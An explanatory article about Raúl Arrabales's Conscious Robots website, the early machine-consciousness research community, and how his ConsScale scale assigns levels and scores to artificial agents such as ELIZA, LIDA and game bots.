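# Conscious Robots: Raúl Arrabales's website on machine consciousness and the ConsScale rating scale

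## What is Conscious Robots, and what part did it play in early machine-consciousness research?

Conscious Robots (Conscious-Robots.com) is a website about machine consciousness, the research field that tries to build or model consciousness in artificial systems. Raúl Arrabales Moreno, a Spanish computer scientist, started it in 2006, the year he began a doctorate in artificial intelligence at Carlos III University of Madrid. In its first years it offered news, profiles of researchers, discussion forums and free code for simulating robots. Arrabales also presented ConsScale there, a scale for rating how far an artificial agent (a robot or program that senses an environment and acts in it) has developed the abilities that people associate with consciousness. Today the site is his personal blog.

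### The field in the 2000s

When Arrabales opened the site, machine consciousness was a small field whose researchers had only recently begun to organise. They held symposia at Cold Spring Harbor in the United States and Skövde in Sweden in 2001, and a workshop at Agrigento in Sicily in 2005. The *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* followed in 2009. In a post of 4 November, Arrabales (2006) wrote that the concept was not really new, but that people in AI had newly started to apply current scientific and philosophical models of consciousness.

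The term "machine consciousness" covered some very different projects. In *Progress in machine consciousness* (2008), David Gamez, then at the University of Essex, sorted them into four kinds: machines that behave like conscious beings; machines with cognitive abilities associated with consciousness, such as imagination; machines whose architecture, according to some theory, causes or correlates with human consciousness; and machines that have experiences. A team could succeed at any of the first three without knowing whether its machine had experiences.

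This rests on the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between two senses of "conscious". Access consciousness is the availability of information to a system for reasoning, report and control of behaviour. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, such as what it is like to see red or feel pain. Philosophers call these felt qualities qualia. Arrabales illustrated the problem in a 2009 interview with Jaramillo, *Consciousness Evolves Besides Genetics*. If he kicks you in the leg, he said, you feel pain. But if he kicks a robot that behaves exactly like a human, does it feel anything, or is it "just like a zombie without inner experience"? He said that nobody could answer this yet.

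Most working systems of the period aimed at access consciousness. One was IDA, which the American computer scientist Stan Franklin built to match US Navy sailors with new postings. Ingenia's *Reverse Engineering the Mind* explains IDA's limits with the example of Florida, which the program might represent only as the symbol "FL". IDA could propose Florida as a posting, but it could not describe what being there is like unless a programmer supplied the description. Franklin said that IDA had no phenomenology.

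IDA follows global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in 1988 and Arrabales later used as the basis of his own software. According to the theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, most of them unconscious. Their contents compete for attention, and content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many processes at once. Baars compared this to a theatre in which a spotlight picks out one actor and everyone in the dark audience sees the same thing. Engineers liked the theory because they could program its parts: a set of specialist processes, a rule for choosing a winner and a channel for broadcasting it. It is primarily a theory of access to information, and researchers disagree about whether it also explains experience.

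### A doctoral student's way into the field

Arrabales was new to machine consciousness research, having spent the years before his doctorate working on internet television and video on demand for telecommunications companies, according to the *Curriculum Vitae* on his site. He wrote his first paper in the field, *A Machine Consciousness Approach to Autonomous Mobile Robotics* (2006), with Araceli Sanchis for a workshop at a large AI conference in Boston. In a journal article, *Applying machine consciousness models in autonomous situated agents* (2008), they surveyed existing attempts to implement theories of consciousness and proposed their own functional approach.

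In August 2008 Arrabales was an intern at the Nokia Research Center in Helsinki under Pentti Haikonen, who designed electronic circuits for robots he hoped would be conscious. From June to October 2009 he was a visiting research fellow at the University of Sussex's Sackler Centre for Consciousness Science, where Anil Seth and Owen Holland supervised him. He finished his doctorate in 2011 and sat on the editorial board of the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*.

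Arrabales profiled each of his three hosts on the site before he went to work with them. He posted a profile of Holland around the end of 2006, one of Haikonen on 31 January 2008, and one of Seth a few months before his stay in Sussex. This isn't enough to conclude that the profiles got him the invitations, but much of the early site reads like the public notebook of a student learning who worked in the field.

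### What the site published

In *What is Conscious-Robots.com?*, Arrabales defined his subject as "producing consciousness in an artificial device (like a robot) using engineering techniques" and included topics "from philosophy to genetic programming". The earliest reliably dated post, from September 2006, reported that a Cambridge team had found signs of awareness in a patient in a vegetative state, whose brain scans matched those of healthy volunteers when she followed spoken instructions (Conscious Robots, 2006).

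That autumn Arrabales added short summaries of global workspace theory, of IDA and its successor LIDA, and of CERA, an early version of his own architecture. Later summaries covered rival theories, among them Daniel Dennett's multiple drafts, Antonio Damasio's account of the self and the information integration theory. The profiles eventually covered most of the people then active in the field, including Igor Aleksander, Aaron Sloman, Antonio Chella and Murray Shanahan. A first page on ConsScale appeared in 2007.

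The book reviews were informal. Arrabales posted about Dennett's *Consciousness Explained* on 13 November 2006, before he had quite finished it. He reviewed Jay Ingram's *Theatre of the Mind* on 18 September 2007. In 2008 he reviewed a science-fiction novel, Robert J. Sawyer's *Calculating God*, and felt he had to justify the choice to his readers.

The most practical part of the site was code for Microsoft Robotics Studio, a free package for programming and simulating robots. On 9 August 2007 Arrabales released a maze simulator, adapted from an existing one. He loaded it with an image resembling his own laboratory and replaced the laser rangefinder with simulated sonar, because he was using sonar. This let him test exploration and mapping algorithms without a physical robot. He later added similar modules for bumpers and satellite positioning, modelled on the Pioneer 3DX, the wheeled robot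 in his laboratory. On 22 January 2010 he described the collection in *Conscious-Robots.com Utilities for Robot Simulation*. He had written the modules to work with CERA-CRANIUM, the later form of his architecture, but anyone could reuse them in projects unrelated to consciousness.

### The Nokia workshop

The site came closest to the centre of the field in the summer of 2008. Haikonen hosted a workshop on machine consciousness at Nokia on 21 and 22 August, alongside the Finnish AI conference. Arrabales, his intern that month, helped to organise it and gave an invited talk on ConsScale. In his enthusiastic report for the site, *Nokia Workshop on Machine Consciousness 2008* (2008), Arrabales admitted to being "fairly new to the scientific study of consciousness" and wrote that he had never seen a scientific community question its own principles so openly. He thought that philosophers were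 still arguing but that functional approaches and applications were "now becoming a reality", and he expected remarkable results soon. Haikonen added a note thanking him for his help.

Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher who also spoke there, was less enthusiastic. In *Machine Consciousness (report from the Nokia Workshop)* (2008), on his blog The Multiverse According to Ben, he was pleased that a large company took the subject seriously, but he did not think the meeting had broken new philosophical ground. The participants disagreed about where consciousness begins. Some held that essentially any machine with a working loop of perception, action and control was conscious, while others required a higher level of self-reflection. Goertzel thinks that everything is conscious to some degree, and said he was the only person there to argue for this openly. He complained that discussions of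 consciousness tend to get stuck on such basic disagreements and never reach particular questions about particular systems.

The two accounts are compatible, because Arrabales was describing the mood and Goertzel was describing the state of the argument. Goertzel's account better explains why someone might want an agreed scale.

Conscious Robots put the proceedings online on 4 November 2008. They contain Haikonen's preface, the programme, and the abstracts and papers, beginning with Aleksander's opening talk. This was the site's clearest service to the field as a whole.

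### Doan and Haikonen on whether a machine would be conscious

In December 2009 Arrabales published a long article about Haikonen's work by a contributor, Trung Doan, and invited Haikonen to respond. The exchange shows what people in the field meant when they called a design conscious.

Doan's *Pentti Haikonen's architecture for conscious machines* starts with a camera pointed at a yellow ball. A circuit turns the image into perhaps 10,000 on-or-off signals, each standing for a feature such as roundness or yellow. The machine represents the ball by this pattern of signals, not by a picture or a table of measurements. The signals go to groups of artificial neurons. Each neuron has one main input and thousands of associative inputs from elsewhere in the machine. When an associative input is active together with the main input often enough, the connection between them becomes permanent. After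 that, the associative signals can fire the neuron without the main input.

Doan gives the example of a group of 1,000 neurons whose main inputs carry sound. Each neuron also has 15,000 associative inputs, 10,000 of them from the camera, which makes 15 million associative connections in all. Someone repeatedly says "ball" while the machine looks at balls. Later, the sight of a ball is enough to fire, say, 270 of the neurons, and that pattern is the machine's stored version of the word. If the pattern goes to a speaker, the machine says "ball". If it goes back into the circuits for hearing, the effect is much as if the machine had heard the word, and Doan calls this inner speech.

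The case for consciousness rests on this kind of loop. One pattern evokes others (a blue ball, a ball rolling, a ball that once hit the machine), so a stream of images runs through the circuits even when the machine is standing still. Haikonen's design feeds that stream back into the circuits that handle perception, and so, Doan argues, the machine perceives its own mental flow. A cow probably has a flow of images too, but in Doan's view a cow that does not know about the flow is not conscious. If consciousness is all-or-nothing, and the bar is not set at the level of human adults, Doan would call the Haikonen machine conscious. If it comes in degrees, Doan would place the machine on ConsScale below human toddlers and possibly level with some animals. (Goertzel had made much the same guess after the Nokia workshop: perhaps a conscious intelligence at the level of an animal, but nothing close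 to a human one.)

Doan also objected that the theory did not explain how the machine would work out that it is an "I" itself, and that the perceptions and emotions inside it are its own. The machine might learn that each person who points to himself and says "I" is an "I", and might even recognise itself in a mirror, without reaching either conclusion. Doan thought nobody could settle the matter until someone built the machine and let it grow up.

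Haikonen's reply, *Haikonen's comment on article by Doan*, went up on 16 December. He accepted most of the description but corrected one part. Doan had described the machine as following explicit rules about pain and pleasure, such as "avoid bad things". Haikonen said there were no such rules, apart from some hardwired reactions. Signals from damage detectors interrupt whatever the machine is doing, giving another activity a chance to take over and perhaps remedy the situation. Pleasure similarly sustains the current activity. The machine learns by itself what to avoid and what to seek, and only someone simulating it on a computer would have to write rules.

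Haikonen was more careful than Doan about whether the machine was conscious. He wrote that it may be, since it perceives its surroundings and its own body and can introspect, but that all of this could happen subconsciously, as most human mental processes do. He distinguished conscious from subconscious processes by reportability, which he said his design has because each part of the machine can report its content to the other parts and to outside observers. In Block's terms this is access consciousness. Haikonen's final criterion was qualia, and he said only that his architecture was designed to meet their "assumed prerequisites". He added that this applied to a machine built in hardware, and that software versions might be educational but "will lack qualia, I am sure".

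Haikonen gave no argument for that last claim in the comment, but referred readers to his article in the new journal. He did not respond to Doan's objection about the "I". If Haikonen was right, no program could have experiences, however well it performed. That would include CERA-CRANIUM, the architecture Arrabales was developing.

Arrabales used the format again in 2010, when he summarised a talk by the psychologist Kevin O'Regan on how to make a robot that feels and published an invited discussion of it. The site came closest to being a venue for research in these exchanges, but it mostly pointed readers to work others had published elsewhere.

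### Who read it

When Arrabales relaunched the site in early 2016, he wrote in *Conscious-Robots Reloaded!* that it had drawn almost one million page views and more than 200,000 unique users, along with "some nasty hacker attacks". He recalled its reputation as the "official unofficial site" of the machine-consciousness research community, and joked that this was not hard to achieve for "the only guy in town". His figures, which nobody else appears to have checked, average about sixty new visitors a day over nine years, with fewer than five page views each. That is respectable for a specialist site run by one student.

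There is some outside evidence that people knew of the site, though most of it comes from Arrabales's own *Media Appearances* page. The strongest evidence concerns robotics. He lists a community page that Microsoft gave the site in August 2007, a partnership with Microsoft's robotics group from January 2008, and mentions of him in two programming handbooks published that spring. The Spanish-language outlet Tercera Cultura named the site when it interviewed him in December 2008, and Jaramillo had read the blog before talking to him. The page also lists *New Scientist* articles from 2010 and an *Aeon* essay from 2016, but these may well have been about his research, which by then included a win in the BotPrize, a contest for humanlike game characters. This supports a modest version of the reputation he claimed. People working on machine consciousness or on Microsoft's robotics software could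 easily have come across the site, but the evidence doesn't show whether it influenced what any of them built.

From 2006, visitors could vote in a front-page poll on whether robots can become conscious. More than 1,100 had voted when Arrabales published the results in *Most people think robots will become conscious* (2016). About 85% expected machine consciousness to become a reality, almost 72% thought robots would become as conscious as humans, and 4.3% considered it impossible.

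The title overstates what the poll showed, as Arrabales more or less conceded in the post. He wrote that the voters were "not exactly a simple random sample", and he expected followers of a site about conscious robots to lean strongly towards believing in them. Few users voted, only about one in 200 by his visitor count, and those who did may have been the keenest. The question was also unclear about which kind of consciousness was meant, so someone who expects robots to report on their own states and someone who expects them to feel pain could both have voted yes. The result therefore describes the site's enthusiasts and can't be used to estimate what the public or researchers believed.

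### After 2010

The blog's index shows when Arrabales was busy with the site. Of the English posts that survive, 140 date from between autumn 2006 and early 2010, which is roughly forty a year. About forty more fall between then and the relaunch, and only twenty in the ten years since. (Individual dates need some care. The archive now files *What is Conscious-Robots.com?* under 2004, although the text mentions software from 2008.)

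The slowdown is consistent with changes in his career. In 2010 he co-founded a company to develop humanlike game characters. He completed his doctorate in 2011 and left Carlos III University in 2012, then worked mainly in data science and took degrees in psychology. In a 2026 essay on the site, *Should We Solve Access Consciousness Before the Hard Problem?*, he says he stepped away from machine-consciousness research about fifteen years earlier.

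Arrabales posted less often after the relaunch than he had in the site's earlier years. By the end of 2017 he had published only four posts besides the announcement, one of them about Sony's robot dog. Later subjects include grief, difficulty in recognising one's own emotions, a chatbot for psychological screening and an introduction to machine learning without mathematics. By August 2026 the site had become the English edition of his Spanish blog, *La Máquina Consciente* ("The Conscious Machine"), with pages for his books, media appearances and CV. Its two newest posts, the essay and a notice of a forthcoming book by Haikonen, are about consciousness again.

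Much of what made the old site useful to others is gone. Arrabales could not recover the thousands of forum messages or the old Spanish version. He had also kept a searchable database of papers on machine consciousness from 2008 to 2014, but when a reader asked where the papers were, he replied that he no longer had the resources to maintain it. The page for the Nokia workshop still lists the talks, but shows "PDF unavailable" where it used to link to the preface and programme.

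## How does ConsScale assign a level and a score?

Participants at the Nokia workshop could not agree on where consciousness begins, but the scale Arrabales presented there did not require such agreement. In *ConsScale*, Arrabales Moreno, Ledezma Espino and Sanchis de Miguel (2008) held that consciousness comes in degrees, rather than being an on/off property, and that engineers could build it up one degree at a time. Arrabales's co-authors, Agapito Ledezma and Araceli Sanchis, were also supervising his doctorate.

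ConsScale gives each agent a level from −1 to 11 and a ConsScale Quantitative Score (CQS) from 0 to 1,000. Both depend on the same checklist of abilities.

### Why the levels come in this order

Arrabales and his co-authors based the order of the levels on evolution and child development. They argued that in both, complex learning and higher mental skills appear together with higher degrees of consciousness. Human development is also the most advanced known example of a conscious agent coming into being, so they treated it as the best available plan for building one.

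They gave some reasons for thinking that the order isn't just an accident of history. A creature generally acts before it understands, since it has to explore before it can make sense of what it perceives. An emotion occurs in the body before the creature feels it. And an agent that could imagine things but couldn't adapt to or explore its surroundings would be no use as a step towards a conscious agent.

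ConsScale rests on the common assumption that consciousness comes in degrees. In *Strategies for Measuring Machine Consciousness*, Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis (2009) put "graded property" first in a list of facts about consciousness, but conceded that parts of the list were controversial. The order of the scale's levels is also open to question. In *Establishing a Roadmap and Metrics for Conscious Machines Development* (2009), they granted that other roadmaps were possible and that nobody knew whether this one was the best.

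### The thirteen levels

The table follows revision 2.1 of the scale, as Conscious Robots lists it. The ages are those of children the authors considered comparable. The last column gives the number of skills an agent must show at each level, which matters for the score.

| Level | Defining ability | Biological analogy | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 Disembodied | None: no clear boundary with the environment | Amino acid in a protein | 0 |
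| 0 Isolated | None: a body, but no processing | Isolated chromosome | 0 |
| 1 Decontrolled | None: sensors or effectors with no working link between them | Dead bacteria | 0 |
| 2 Reactive | Fixed reflexes | Virus | 1 |
| 3 Adaptive | Learning new reflexes; sensing its own body | Earthworm; 1 month | 2 |
| 4 Attentional | Selecting what matters and judging it good or bad | Fish; 5 months | 10 |
| 5 Executive | Switching between several goals | Four-legged mammal; 9 months | 5 |
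| 6 Emotional | Assessing its own state; generalising lessons | Monkey; 1 year | 5 |
| 7 Self-Conscious | Recognising itself; planning with itself as an actor | Monkey; 18 months | 7 |
| 8 Empathic | Treating others as selves; making tools | Chimpanzee; 2 years | 5 |
| 9 Social | Lying and cunning; reporting mental content | Human; 4 years | 4 |
| 10 Human-Like | Accurate verbal report; advancing culture and technology | Human adult | 4 |
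| 11 Super-Conscious | Running several streams of consciousness in one self | None | 1 |

The bottom three ranks are reference points for things that are not yet agents. The top rank is speculative because the authors knew of no example in nature and could not think of a conclusive test for it.

An agent can have a ConsScale level without being conscious. According to Conscious Robots' *ConsScale Levels of Consciousness*, an agent can be regarded as conscious to some extent only from level 6, and self-consciousness begins at level 7. On this account, an agent must first have the abilities covered by levels 2 to 5.

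### From "I know" to "I know you know I know"

Levels 6 to 9 follow the growth of theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others. The developmental psychologist Michael Lewis divided its growth in children into four stages, and ConsScale assigns one stage to each level.

"I know" belongs to level 6. The agent has emotions about its own condition as well as about objects around it, and it represents how those emotions affect its body. ConsScale uses Damasio's term "feelings" for these representations. The self is still implicit because the agent has no symbol for it.

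At level 7 the agent has that symbol and can think about its own thoughts ("I know I know"). It can include itself as an actor in a plan and check afterwards whether the plan worked. The reference test is the mirror test, in which an animal or robot has to recognise its own reflection.

"I know you know" means that the agent models others as selves with minds of their own. At level 8 it can use these models to learn by imitation and to cooperate on a shared goal. At level 9 the agent also recognises that others have a model of *it* ("I know you know I know"). It can then lie, because lying means trying to change what someone else believes.

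*Assessing and Characterizing the Cognitive Power of Machine Consciousness Implementations* (Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis, 2009) describes how a computer-controlled character, or bot, in a shooting game might behave at different ConsScale levels. A level 6 bot that is badly hurt, with no health packs nearby, avoids every risk as if it were scared. A level 7 bot might pick up a barrel and use it as a shield. A level 8 bot puts itself in an enemy's place, predicts the escape route and blocks it, and a level 9 bot prepares an ambush. The paper offers these as examples of what to look for, and notes that existing bots did not show most of the higher behaviours.

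### Components, skills and the rule for levels

A rater places an agent on the scale by looking at how it is built and what it can do. The scale describes the required parts, called architectural components, abstractly so that it can apply to any technology. The basic components are a body (physical or simulated), sensors for the outside world, sensors for the body itself, effectors for acting, memory, and machinery that turns what the agent senses into action. That machinery can be a single module or a set of processes spread across the whole system.

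The remaining components correspond roughly to successive levels. Attention goes with level 4, a memory that can hold several contexts with level 5, and a mechanism for assessing the agent's own state with level 6. The later components are representations of the self and of other selves, then mechanisms for accurate report and accurate *verbal* report, and finally a mechanism for synchronising several streams of consciousness.

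Cognitive skills are the abilities these parts are supposed to produce. Revision 2.1 has 44 of them, each with a code. For example, CS4,6 is the sixth skill at level 4, learning by trial and error. The skills vary widely in difficulty, from evaluating progress towards a single goal (CS4,8) to passing the Turing test (CS10,2) and developing a civilisation as a group of agents (CS10,4).

An agent reaches a level only if it has every skill at that level and at all the levels below. Arrabales gives the example of a system that does well at levels 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 but lacks a skill at level 4, so its level is 3. A system with every skill up to level 4 and none above it ranks higher. Similarly, a robot that recognises itself in a mirror does not count as Self-Conscious until it also has all the lower-level skills.

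### Turning the checklist into a number

Under the level rule, an agent that has completed level 3 gets the same rank whether it has none of the ten level 4 skills or nine of them. Arrabales wanted a number that would distinguish such agents and accommodate unusual mixtures of skills. He also thought it could serve as a fitness function, the measure an evolutionary algorithm uses to decide which designs to keep.

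The calculation has three steps, and the code in Conscious Robots' *ConsScale Source Code* matches the equations in the 2009 paper. It starts with a result for each level *i* from 2 to 11:

Lᵢ = (n + 10 − Jᵢ)³ / 1,000

Here n is the number of skills the agent has at that level, Jᵢ is the number of skills the level contains, and 10 is the largest number of skills in any level. Lᵢ is 0 if n is 0, and it is always 1 if the agent has every skill at that level.

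Because of the cube, each additional skill at a level adds more to the result than the one before. At level 4, the first skill adds 0.001, while the tenth raises the result from 0.729 to 1. Arrabales chose the cube to reflect synergy, because he expected a new skill to be worth more to an agent that already had others to combine it with.

He also meant Lᵢ to measure how much of a level an agent had completed, regardless of how many skills the level contained. The formula achieves this only for complete levels. Half the skills at level 4 (five of ten) give 0.125, but half the skills at level 9 (two of four) give 0.512, because the formula adds 10 − Jᵢ, which is larger for levels with fewer skills.

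The next step combines the ten results into the Cumulative Level Score:

CLS = sum of (Lᵢ / (i − 1))², for i = 2 to 11

Dividing by i − 1 makes the low levels count most. After squaring, a complete level 2 contributes 1, a complete level 3 contributes a quarter, and a complete level 11 contributes a hundredth. An agent therefore can't make up for missing lower-level skills with advanced ones. Squaring also reduces the contribution of incomplete levels.

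The last step stretches the CLS onto a scale from 0 to 1,000:

CQS = (exp(CLS⁵ / K) + a) / 10

Arrabales gives the constants as a = −1 and K = 0.97062765. They only fix the two ends of the scale and don't come from measurements of animals or machines. When CLS is 0, the exponential equals 1, so a has to be −1 for the score to be 0. K is set so that the highest possible CLS, 1.549768, gives a score of 1,000.

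The next table shows the effect on "pure" agents, which have every skill up to their level and none above it.

| Level | Added to CLS | CLS | CQS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 1.250 | 2.22 |
| 4 | 0.111 | 1.361 | 12.21 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 1.424 | 41.23 |
| 6 | 0.040 | 1.464 | 101.08 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 1.491 | 200.03 |
| 8 | 0.020 | 1.512 | 341.45 |
| 9 | 0.016 | 1.527 | 524.54 |
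| 10 | 0.012 | 1.540 | 745.74 |
| 11 | 0.010 | 1.550 | 1,000.00 |

Each level adds less to the CLS than the one before but raises the CQS by more. The exponential restores the weight that the division took from the high levels, but only for agents that also have the low levels. For example, an agent with every skill on the list except fixed reflexes, the only skill at level 2, has a CLS of about 0.55 and a CQS of about 0.005 out of 1,000.

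Arrabales wrote that you can tell an agent's level from its CQS if you treat each level as either complete or incomplete. For example, a score of 2.83 is between 2.22 (level 3) and 12.21 (level 4), so it indicates level 3 with some higher-level skills. This usually works for agents that follow the intended order, but it can fail for others. If an agent has every skill at levels 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 and none at level 4, the rule puts it at level 3, but the formula gives it 17.3, which looks like a level 4 score. A reader therefore needs both the level and the score.

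A single number also doesn't show which abilities an agent has. Arrabales and his colleagues recommended plotting the separate Lᵢ values on a radar chart, with one spoke for each level from 2 to 10. They credited the idea to Trung Doan, who wrote the site's article on Haikonen.

### ELIZA worked by hand

ELIZA, the chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in 1966, shows how the scale treats an agent with one impressive ability but few of the more basic ones. The program finds keywords in what a user types and uses a script to turn them into a reply. ConsScale can rate such a program because sending a message counts as an action, just as a physical movement does, according to Conscious Robots' *ConsScale Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

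Conscious Robots credits ELIZA with five skills, based on its design, not on tests. The first is having fixed responses (CS2,1). The next three are selecting relevant information from its input, its possible actions and its memory (CS4,1 to CS4,3). The fifth is accurately reporting mental content (CS9,3). This last credit is generous, because ELIZA rearranges its users' words.

| Level | Skills met | Lᵢ | (Lᵢ / (i − 1))² |
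|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 of 1 | 10³ / 1,000 = 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 of 10 | 3³ / 1,000 = 0.027 | 0.000081 |
| 9 | 1 of 4 | 7³ / 1,000 = 0.343 | 0.001838 |

All the other levels give 0, so the CLS is about 1.0019. Its fifth power is 1.0096, and dividing by K gives 1.0402. The exponential of that is 2.830. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 10 gives a CQS of 0.18.

This is, to two decimal places, the score of a machine that has only reflexes. ELIZA is at level 2, Reactive, because it has neither of the skills at level 3. The site explains that well-formed replies matter only if the content behind them comes from a suitable combination of lower abilities.

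If ELIZA gained the other three skills at level 9, including lying and the ability to develop a culture, its score would rise only to 0.20. Gaining the two skills at level 3 instead would raise its score to 2.28.

According to the 2009 paper, skills count towards a level only if the agent has the architectural components for that level, but the published code for Lᵢ counts skills without checking components. The site's entry for ELIZA lists no attention mechanism and no mechanism for accurate report, so under a strict reading of the rule, levels 4 and 9 should contribute nothing to its score. The score rounds to 0.18 either way.

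### How the scale changed

The blog files its first post on the scale, *ConsScale. A Scale for Measuring Machine Consciousness*, under 2007. The post describes the CQS and links to a calculator, so Arrabales must have rewritten it later, and it isn't evidence of what ConsScale looked like in 2007.

The earliest detailed version of ConsScale is in *Criteria for Consciousness in Artificial Intelligent Agents*, a paper by Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis for a workshop in Estoril, Portugal, on 12 May 2008. It already had all thirteen levels, the basic components and Lewis's four stages, but Level 3 was called "Rational" and there was no numerical score. By the Nokia workshop that August, Level 3 had become "Adaptive", and the authors defended a strictly linear scale with no hybrid levels. The list of 44 skills and the formulas appeared in the paper that Arrabales presented in Hong Kong in June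 2009. The formulas could score hybrid agents, although the level rule still gave those agents no rank of their own.

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, a philosophical journal, published *ConsScale* in March 2010. The paper offered the levels for classifying agents and the score as a rough guide for comparing them. In December, *The Cognitive Development of Machine Consciousness Implementations* (2010) replaced the scale's single line of 2008 with a partially ordered set, in which some skills depend on others but not every pair of skills has an order. This made the claims about order specific to particular skills. Arrabales also gave ConsScale a chapter in his thesis, *Evaluation and Development of Consciousness in Artificial Cognitive Systems* (2011).

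The most recent version, 3.1, is the online *ConsScale Generic Calculator* (January 2016). Five skills that were at level 4 in revision 2.1 are now at level 3. These are selecting relevant information from the senses, from possible actions and from memory, evaluating what the agent selects, and choosing what to store. Level 3 now requires seven skills instead of two, so it is much harder to reach. Level 4 is still called Attentional, although the selection skills that had defined attention are now at level 3.

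Levels 5 to 8 each gained a skill concerned with inner content. The new level 7 skill, for example, is to represent a continuous inner flow of percepts and report it to oneself, which is close to what Doan and Haikonen had discussed on the site. The skill of adapting the environment to the agent's needs moved from level 10 to level 9. The scale now has 48 skills.

Pure agents keep their old scores under the published formula, because a complete level still counts as 1. The scores of mixed agents can change. For example, ELIZA's three selection skills now belong to level 3, where they carry more weight, and its CQS rises from 0.18 to 0.20, though it remains at level 2.

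## What ratings did ConsScale produce, and how were they obtained?

Arrabales based most of the published ratings, like ELIZA's, on the system's design, without testing it. The main exceptions are a few shooting-game characters that he and his colleagues built and could watch in action.

### Standard and simplified ratings

On Conscious Robots, Arrabales describes two ways of rating an agent. A standard rating requires a working agent and a particular setting, such as a video game. The rater inspects the agent to find its architectural components, then devises a test for each cognitive skill in that setting. Where possible, an agent should pass the test for an advanced skill only if it also has the skills below it. This takes a lot of work, and the tests don't carry over from one setting to another. Arrabales points out that even the Turing test has its own setting, conversation with people.

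A simplified rating requires only a description of the system, so it can be used for systems that nobody has built. The rater assumes that the system has all the components and skills its design calls for, enters them in the online calculator and gets a score within seconds. If the system would have to develop first, as a child does, the rater credits it with the level it could eventually reach. Arrabales calls the result "probably too optimistic" and recommends a standard rating for any system that already exists.

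### Systems rated from their designs

Besides ELIZA, the site lists four simplified ratings.

| System | Stage when rated | Skills above its level | Level | CQS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Unreal Tournament 2004* bot | Working program | Six at level 4, two at level 5 | 3 | 2.69 |
| Functional imagination on CRONOS | Minimal working version | One at level 7 | 4 | 12.24 |
| LIDA | Partly built | One at level 7 | 6 | 101.36 |
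| Haikonen's architecture | Design | Four at level 7, one at level 9 | 6 | 114.16 |

Hugo Gravato Marques and Owen Holland gave CRONOS, a humanlike robot, a mechanism for simulating its actions, and what it would sense as a result, before it acted. Arrabales thought the robot could score much higher if they added the ability to switch between tasks, which belongs to level 5.

The two level 6 ratings are for untested designs. Franklin's team had not finished LIDA, and nobody had built a full Haikonen machine. Testing could greatly change such ratings. If LIDA lacked just one of the ten level 4 skills, it would drop to level 3 and its score would fall from 101.36 to about 32.

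Haikonen's lead over LIDA is also shaky. It comes mostly from four level 7 skills concerned with the self, including self-recognition. But Arrabales himself commented on the rating that someone would have to build and test the machine to find out whether it can develop a model of itself, and he lists no component for representing the self. Doan had raised much the same doubt in his article. Without those four skills, Haikonen's score would be about 105.6.

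Arrabales and colleagues were more sober about the state of the field in their 2009 paper on game characters. They compared the scale's radar chart to a clock face and placed existing systems mostly within the first three hours, or roughly levels 2 to 4.

### The bots of 2009

The closest thing to a standard rating with published scores is a study in the 2009 paper that introduced the formulas. Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis built three bots for *Unreal Tournament 3*, a first-person shooter in which each player sees through the eyes of an armed character and tries to kill as many others as possible before time runs out. The bots could run, turn and fire. They could also see other bots, detect contact, count their ammunition and register damage to their own bodies. The researchers could watch them as spectators or by joining the game, and a separate display showed data from inside each bot.

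Reactive-Bot had several fixed reflexes, such as backing away when it bumped into another bot. These gave it the only skill at level 2 and a score of 0.18. Adaptive-Bot started with the bumping reflex alone but could learn others through reinforcement, such as running somewhere safer when it was taking more damage. It reached level 3 and scored 2.22.

Attentional-Bot could pick out other bots, judge whether they were friends or enemies, and escape from attackers. The researchers credited it with six of the ten level 4 skills, so despite its name it was at level 3, with a score of 2.38. They expected it to score much higher if it could learn by trial and error, evaluate its own performance and plan. By the formula, those three skills would raise its score to 5.15 but leave it at level 3.

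The study demonstrates the procedure more than it tests the scale. The researchers designed each bot to have particular skills and then confirmed that it had them, but they did not report the number of trials or failures.

The *Unreal Tournament 2004* bot in the table is a similar program, but its listed score of 2.69, which also appears in the Conscious Robots FAQ, does not match the published formula. Arrabales credits the bot with every skill at levels 2 and 3, six at level 4 and two at level 5. The formula gives 0.216 for level 4 and 0.343 for level 5, so the CLS is 1.2625 and the CQS is 2.62. One more skill at level 6 or level 9 would bring the score to 2.69, so Arrabales may have left a skill off the list, or he may have made a mistake. The bot is at level 3 with either score.

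### How CERA-CRANIUM controls a game character

All these bots ran on versions of Arrabales's architecture. He and Jorge Muñoz, a colleague at Carlos III University, used it again for CC-Bot2, which they entered in the 2K BotPrize in 2010. They explain how it works in *The awakening of conscious bots*.

CRANIUM runs many small programs, called specialised processors, side by side. Some detect conditions, such as an approaching player, and others propose behaviour, such as running away. They exchange their results in two shared workspaces, one for simple data ("I am being damaged") and one for content that bears on the bot's goals ("enemy x is attacking me"). CERA is the layered control system around these workspaces. Its lowest layer connects the bot to the game, and its highest, the core layer, directs attention.

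When an enemy comes into view, the following happens:

1. A detector registers the enemy and puts an "enemy detected" message into the workspace.
2. A second processor picks up the message, chooses which enemy to shoot and issues a fire action.
3. Two more processors respond to the fire action. One aims and shoots, while the other proposes movements to avoid enemy fire.
4. These movements compete with other proposals, such as wandering at random. They have higher priority, so the bot will probably dodge.

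Attention matters more when several enemies attack at once. The core layer sets an "active context", such as the area to the bot's left, and the system favours information and actions close to it in space and time. If an enemy is on the left, "shoot to the left" will probably be chosen over "shoot to the right". The bot carries out the most active action, perceives the consequences and repeats the cycle. Arrabales thus used the competition in global workspace theory to select the bot's actions.

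CC-Bot2 was a partial version of the architecture, with only the attention mechanism in its core layer. Arrabales and Muñoz still planned to add emotions, memory for past episodes, several kinds of learning and a model of the self.

### The 2K BotPrize

Philip Hingston, a computer scientist at Edith Cowan University in Australia, started the BotPrize in 2008 as a Turing test for game bots. In the first two contests, each judge played ten-minute matches against one human and one bot, then rated how human each seemed. To win the main prize, a bot had to convince four of the five judges that it was human, and none did. Arrabales entered in 2009 but finished outside the top five. He said in Softpedia's *At least in a virtual environment* that he had not had time to program a good bot because he was still adapting the software from his real robots.

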